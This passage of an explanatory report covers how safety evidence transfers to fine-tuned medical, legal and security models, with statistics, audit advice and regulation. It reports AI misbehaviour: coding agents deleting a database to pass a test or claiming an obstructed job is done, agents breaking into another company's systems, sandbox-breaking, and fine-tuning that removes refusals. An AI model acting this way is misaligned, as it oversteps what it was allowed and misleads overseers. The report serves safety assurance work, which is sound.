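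The new tasks led models to write 25 times as much flawed code as a standard set of tasks. The resulting training set was seven times the size of SafeCoder's. Models trained on it were 25.2% to 35.4% more secure than models trained on SafeCoder's data, with no loss of general coding ability. The approach also covers harmless requests, which PolicyAlign's training leaves out.

ProSec's analyser recognises known patterns of bad code, so a model trained on its results may learn to avoid those patterns but still miss flaws that depend on how a whole system fits together. For example, a lookup might use a safe query but show any employee every customer's records.

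*PurpCode* (2025) describes a model that works out what the user wants, reasons about the security risks, and then writes the program. In one example, a user asks for software that will run any code it receives. Qwen3-235B, a much larger general model, mentioned the danger briefly but added no protection. PurpCode-32B wrote a version that runs only approved pieces of code in an isolated environment. The example is hand-picked, but it illustrates the behaviour a developer should want, because the user still gets a working program. The method resembles deliberative alignment, with secure coding practice in place of a safety policy.

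### Coding agents that stay within the task

Many coding models now work as agents, which read files, run commands and change programs with little supervision. An agent can write secure code and still do something its user never authorised, such as deleting a database to make a failing test pass. It can also work around an obstacle and report that the job is done. Refusal tests and code analysers would miss both faults.

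A developer can use a runtime prompt to tell an agent to stay within its task and report every obstacle. Context distillation is an obvious way to move such instructions into the weights. But the training tasks would have to include obstacles such as missing files, denied permissions and tests that can't pass, because otherwise the teacher would have none to report.

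## Safety assurance for deployed specialist models

A hospital or law firm deciding whether a specialist model is safe enough to use may want to rely on safety tests of the general model, because its developer has usually published far more of them than anyone will run on the specialist version. How much those tests still apply depends on what has changed since, which could be the weights, the instructions, the filters around the model or the users.

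### A safety case for a medical model

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. Each one has a claim (such as "this model will rarely give patients dangerous advice"), evidence (such as test results), and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

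Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the models it covers. It supports this with four narrower claims about Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, the specific training the covered models received, and an assessment of those models' alignment.

Suppose a hospital had a similar argument for a chat model and then fine-tuned the model on clinical text. Experience with earlier models would still have some value, but the account of the model's training would leave out the fine-tuning, and the alignment assessment would apply to the weights from before it.

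A hospital's own safety case could be simpler. The table shows one for a medical model that answers patients' messages.

| Step in the argument | Usual evidence | After specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| The general model rarely gives dangerous answers | The developer's safety tests | Still true, but of a different model |
| The medical model is as careful as the general one | Often none | Unsupported until both models take the same tests |
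| The test requests resemble patients' messages | Samples of real messages | Weaker, because patients and general users ask different things |
| The scores count dangerous answers correctly | Answers that people have also marked | Weaker, because training can change how answers look |
| Filters and staff catch most remaining errors | Tests of the filters and records of past errors | Holds only if the hospital has the same filters and enough staff |

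The safety argument fails most clearly where it assumes that the medical model is as careful as the general one. In the 216-run study, fine-tuning Gemma-2-2B on legal data raised its attack success rate by less than one point, while fine-tuning it on healthcare data raised the rate by ten. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the original model's score. The scoring can also be wrong. In one case, a curly apostrophe made a legal model seem to have lost most of its refusals.

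The more a developer changes a system after testing it, the less the earlier safety results apply. If only a filter changes, the tests of the model itself remain fully valid. After fine-tuning with LoRA, the old results are a reasonable guide to where problems might be, but a poor guide to how common they are. After distillation into a smaller model with a different architecture, few of the old results apply, though the developer can reuse the test questions on the new model.

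A general model's safety failures probably carry over to its specialist versions more reliably than its passes do. If the general model gives dangerous answers about anaesthetics, a version trained on medical exam questions will most likely give them too, because that training would not correct the fault. If the general model passes, the same training could still have accidentally weakened its refusals.

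A safety case also needs revising when new evidence arrives. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, because the company had become less certain after incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

### No failures in 1,100 tests

MedHarm, described earlier, contains 1,100 dangerous medical requests. A medical model that handles all of them safely could still have a true failure rate above zero, since a model that fails once in 2,000 requests would probably pass too.

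If the failure rate is p and the requests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)¹¹⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1100) ≈ 0.0027

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.27%, or about 27 failures per 10,000 similar requests. A model with a higher rate would have had more than a 95% chance of failing at least once during testing. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives almost the same bound and is easier to remember.

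Whether this is good enough depends on how many dangerous requests the model receives. A service that receives 10,000 requests a month, 1% of them dangerous, would get 1,200 dangerous requests a year, and at the upper bound the model would fail on about three of them. To lower the bound to one failure in 10,000 dangerous requests, the hospital would need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

The bound is much looser for any single category of danger. MedHarm has only 110 requests in each category, so a perfect score on overdoses would still leave an upper bound of 2.7% on the failure rate there. This matters because a model with a low average failure rate can still fail most requests in one category, as Grok-4.3 did.

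The calculation assumes that the test is like a random sample of the dangerous requests patients will send. MedHarm isn't, because language models drafted its requests and every category has the same number. Real patients write short, vague messages with spelling mistakes, and may mention the dangerous part halfway through a conversation. If 5% of their dangerous requests were of a kind that the test leaves out, and the model failed all of those, its overall failure rate would be at least 5%, however many tests it had passed.

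Scoring errors also loosen the upper bound, which doubles to about 0.54% if the judge model detects only half of the dangerous answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states more generally that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

### Comparing a specialist with its starting point

A hospital can learn more by also sending the same 1,100 requests to the general model. Suppose the results are as follows.

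| | Medical model passed | Medical model failed |
|---|---|---|
| General model passed | 1,080 | 12 |
| General model failed | 3 | 5 |

Only the 15 requests on which the models differ say anything about which is safer. If medical training made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3, in either direction, is

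2 × (1 + 15 + 105 + 455) / 2¹⁵ ≈ 0.035

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get zero, one, two or three heads in 15 tosses. A result this uneven would be fairly unusual by chance, so it is reasonable evidence that the medical model is less safe. This calculation is called an exact McNemar test.

Pairing the requests makes the test more sensitive. If the hospital had compared only the totals, 8 failures and 17, the p-value would have been about 0.11, and it might have dismissed the difference as noise.

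A small p-value doesn't mean a large effect. The medical model's failure rate is 0.8 percentage points higher than the general model's, with a rough 95% interval from 0.1 to 1.5 points. Nor does a large p-value show that the models are equally safe. With a split of 8 to 3, the p-value would be 0.23, but the medical model would still have failed five more requests. The hospital should preferably decide in advance on the largest increase it would accept, then approve the model only if the whole interval is below that limit. With a limit of one point, it would not approve the model in the table.

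Chance also affects individual answers. In the Swiss court study, models gave mixed results on 12.9% of requests when asked three times. The hospital should therefore send each request to both models several times and count the results by request, since repeated answers to one request are not independent. It should also test the exact model file it plans to use, because repeating the same fine-tuning with a different random seed can produce a much less safe model.

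### Auditing a prompt and auditing weights

An auditor can easily read a runtime prompt, compare it with last month's version, and see who changed which line. But the prompt contains only the operator's instructions, so someone still has to test whether the model follows them.

The written policy behind a rule is still worth reading after a developer trains the rule into a model's weights. The auditor should also ask for the training data, the teacher model's name and version, and a hash of the weights. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. It changes if the file changes, so the auditor can use it to confirm that the model in use is the one the developer tested. These records show how the developer made the model, but the auditor can only find out whether it follows the policy by testing it.

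*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) describes the values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. It argues that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, while good judgement copes better with unforeseen situations. It mostly favours judgement, which is harder to audit. A simple checklist can establish whether a medical model asks for a child's weight before giving a dose, but experts have to read the model's answers to establish whether it shows good judgement.

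Askell and Carlsmith also warn that training on a narrow rule can have broad effects. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help when people discuss their emotions, even when this doesn't serve them, might learn to care more about protecting itself from blame than about the people it talks to. They give this as Anthropic's current understanding, not as an experimental result, but it fits experiments in which narrow training on bad advice changed a model's behavior in other areas. A developer who retrains a model to change one rule should therefore test again whether it follows the others.

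Checking that a deployed model follows its policy can take many tests. Suppose a policy has 20 rules and a hospital wants an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate for each. The hospital needs about 300 tests per rule without a failure, or 6,000 in all, and has to repeat them each time the model is retrained. The retraining may require few resources, as it did with PolicyAlign.

Strictly, the hospital should repeat the tests after editing a prompt too, because a new line can affect how the model applies the old ones. Editing a prompt is much faster than retraining, but the tests afterwards take just as long. The hospital should also test the model without the prompt, to find out which safeguards would remain if someone deleted it.

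### What Anthropic discloses

Anthropic's constitution, dated January 2026, is for "mainline, general-access" Claude models. In the preface, Anthropic writes that some models for specialised uses "don't fully fit this constitution" and that it will keep evaluating how to make sure its models meet the document's core objectives.

The preface to Anthropic's constitution doesn't exempt specialist models altogether, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to applying the whole constitution to them either. It doesn't name any specialist models or explain which parts don't fit them, and it isn't part of the official constitution. A company that buys access to a specialised Claude model should ask Anthropic which parts apply to that model.

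Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are an easier case. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Mythos's more permissive safeguards as the only difference.

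Both versions have the same weights, so testing the model without its safeguards provides evidence about both. For example, Anthropic ran its standard safety evaluations of the 5.1 generation on Mythos, and the results also apply to the model inside Fable. Neither version had further training that could have removed any caution learned from the constitution.

Tests of Fable's safeguards don't carry over to Mythos, and they involve more than one model. Fable uses classifiers to detect risky requests. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Claude Opus 4.8 answers the cybersecurity requests these classifiers block, and Claude Opus 5 answers the blocked biology requests. A full safety case for Fable therefore needs evidence about all three models and the classifiers that route requests between them.

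These safeguards can change within weeks. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the safeguards took effect in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), by August the company had cut biology blocks by about 85% but still blocked some work in virology and toxicology. In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. A hospital that tested Fable 5 in June should have tested it again in August, even if the model's weights had not changed.

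### What OpenAI discloses

OpenAI's security models are closer to the specialist models in the earlier experiments, because OpenAI trains them further for their field. It released GPT-5.4-Cyber, the first of these models in 2026, in April. Parameter, a news site, quotes OpenAI's description of it as "fine-tuned for cybersecurity use cases" and reports that OpenAI designed it to refuse authorised security work less often. The general GPT-5.4's refusal scores would therefore be a poor guide to how often this version refuses.

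The latest specialist model, GPT-6 Cyber, is a version of the general model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, from November 2026, describes it as finding exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. Staying within scope matters because that July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while working on a test task. OpenAI published a separate system card for GPT-6 Cyber, so customers don't have to rely entirely on the tests of Astra.

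Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, describes the main safety test. The model gets a difficult security task, and other services around the target would be easy to break into. Attacking any of them counts as a violation. Without safety instructions in the prompt, GPT-6 Cyber committed a violation in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber. With the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber committed none.

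This result is one of the clearest signs that a developer can train restraint into a deployed specialist's weights. Without instructions, the model's violation rate is nearly 80 times lower than its predecessor's, so its good behaviour hardly depends on the prompt. But both are security models, so the figures don't show whether specialisation made GPT-6 Cyber more or less restrained than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also based the test on the Hugging Face incident, and a different kind of temptation might produce more violations.

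The strength of the evidence that the instructions help depends on the number of runs. A violation rate of 0.07% could mean one violation in about 1,400 runs, in which case zero violations in another 1,400 runs with the instructions could easily be luck. If it means ten violations in about 14,000 runs, zero in another 14,000 would be strong evidence.

OpenAI uses safeguards beyond the model weights. It limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers, who by default must connect from approved networks. OpenAI says it trained Astra to refuse harmful security requests more reliably and added monitoring that can stop activity that may be unauthorised. A hospital that downloads a model's weights gets none of these protections and has to build its own.

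### Medical rules in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. A manufacturer usually has to apply to the FDA again before significantly changing such software, which would make frequent retraining impractical. The FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans, which it finalised in December 2024 and updated in August 2025, explains how manufacturers can get permission for changes in advance.

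A plan has three parts: a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make, a protocol, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the update will reach users. The manufacturer can then make any change without applying again, as long as the change stays within the plan and passes its tests.

This suits a model that learned its safeguards in training. A manufacturer could plan to retrain a medical model whenever a dosage guideline changes, and commit to testing the old and new versions on the same dangerous requests each time. The plan could set the largest acceptable increase in failures, as in the paired comparison above. Replacing the underlying general model would be much harder to include in the plan, because the manufacturer would have to describe in advance a model that may not exist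 yet.

US law doesn't count decision-support software as a medical device if it meets four conditions, which the FDA explains in guidance it revised in January 2026. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines, and give recommendations to a health professional. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, without relying mainly on the software.

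Moving rules into the weights doesn't help meet that last condition. With a guideline in the prompt, a hospital could at least show the doctor the text the model received. A model that has absorbed the guideline has to cite it and explain how it applies to the patient, and someone has to check that the citation is real. The exclusion also doesn't cover advice given directly to patients, so a company that sells a model to tell parents whether their child has taken a dangerous dose of paracetamol can't use the exclusion to avoid FDA review.

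### The EU's test for a modified model

The EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data since August 2025. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification.

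If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines set a substitute threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for the most powerful models, which the Act treats as a systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for others.

Few specialist models will use close to a third of the compute that went into training their base model. Meta's model card for Llama-3.1-8B reports about 1.46 million GPU-hours of training, a third of which is roughly 490,000. The main medical fine-tuning of Aloe-Beta-8B took almost 550 GPU-hours. GPU-hours are only a rough measure of compute, but the first figure is nearly 900 times the second.

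The test is therefore almost useless for judging safety. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmful examples can remove most of a model's refusals while using a tiny fraction of the threshold compute. The Commission chose a measure that companies can calculate easily, and it works for deciding who has to write the documentation. A hospital would be mistaken to conclude that a modification is minor because its developer hasn't become a provider.

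The Act's duties for high-risk systems depend on what a system is for. These duties include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, and adequate accuracy and security. The high-risk uses include sorting emergency patients by urgency and helping judges research and interpret the law. A hospital that turned a general chat model into an emergency triage tool could become the provider of a high-risk system without changing the model's weights. A law firm's drafting assistant would usually fall outside the judicial category, which concerns courts and dispute resolution.

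None of these high-risk duties applies yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Those other laws still apply in the meantime, so a company that sells medical software in the EU already has to follow its medical device rules.

### Lawyers' duty to check

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies existing professional rules to lawyers who use generative AI. It is advisory, and each state sets its own binding rules. Lawyers don't need to be AI experts, but they need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can do and where it fails. They also have to protect clients' information, supervise how their staff use the tool, and correct any false citation they have given a court.

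How much a lawyer has to check depends on the tool and the task. Under the opinion, a tool made for legal work may need less checking, particularly when the lawyer has good experience with it. In one example, a lawyer who wants summaries of many long contracts first compares the tool's summaries of a small sample with the contracts. If those summaries are accurate, the lawyer doesn't necessarily have to read all the other contracts in full.

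Checking a sample of the model's summaries is sensible, but a small sample is weaker evidence than a lawyer might expect. If 30 summaries contain no serious mistakes, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is still about 9.5%. In a set of 1,000 similar contracts, that could mean 95 bad summaries. A law firm also learns little from the sample about a different task, such as finding precedents, and the sample loses much of its value when the supplier retrains the model. The firm should ask its supplier to announce every new version, and check a new sample each time.

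### Human review that loosens in stages

A safety case can also rest on limits to what a model may do and on people who check its decisions. Suppose a state pilot lets a medical model issue new acne prescriptions without a visit to a doctor, and oversight loosens in stages. A physician has to approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews each decision after the model has made it. After that, a physician checks a sample every week.

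Suppose also that the model can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. This limits the harm from a bad decision, whatever the weights contain. A model that has lost all its caution could still choose the wrong cream or miss a more serious condition, but it couldn't prescribe an opioid.

The stages also produce evidence from real patients, which avoids the main weakness of a test like MedHarm. If the physician finds no serious mistakes in the first 100 cases, the 95% upper bound on their rate is 3.0%. If there are still none after 500 cases, the bound falls to 0.6%. These bounds hold only if the physician notices every mistake and later patients resemble earlier ones. People who join at the start of a pilot may be younger or healthier than those who join later.

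The weekly checks are much slower to detect a problem. If a physician reviews 20 cases a week and the model starts making serious mistakes in 1% of cases, the physician has only an 18% chance of seeing one in any given week. It takes four weeks before the physician is more likely than not to have seen one. By then, other patients may have received bad prescriptions. A larger sample would help, as would choosing more of the unusual cases.

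Retraining is a particular problem for this kind of oversight. If the developer changed the model after the 500th patient, the earlier reviews would apply only to the old version, and reviewers checking a weekly sample might take a month to discover that the new one was worse. The safest response would be to return to physician approval for the next 100 patients. A less expensive one would be to run the new model on all 500 earlier cases and have a physician examine every case where the two models' decisions differ.
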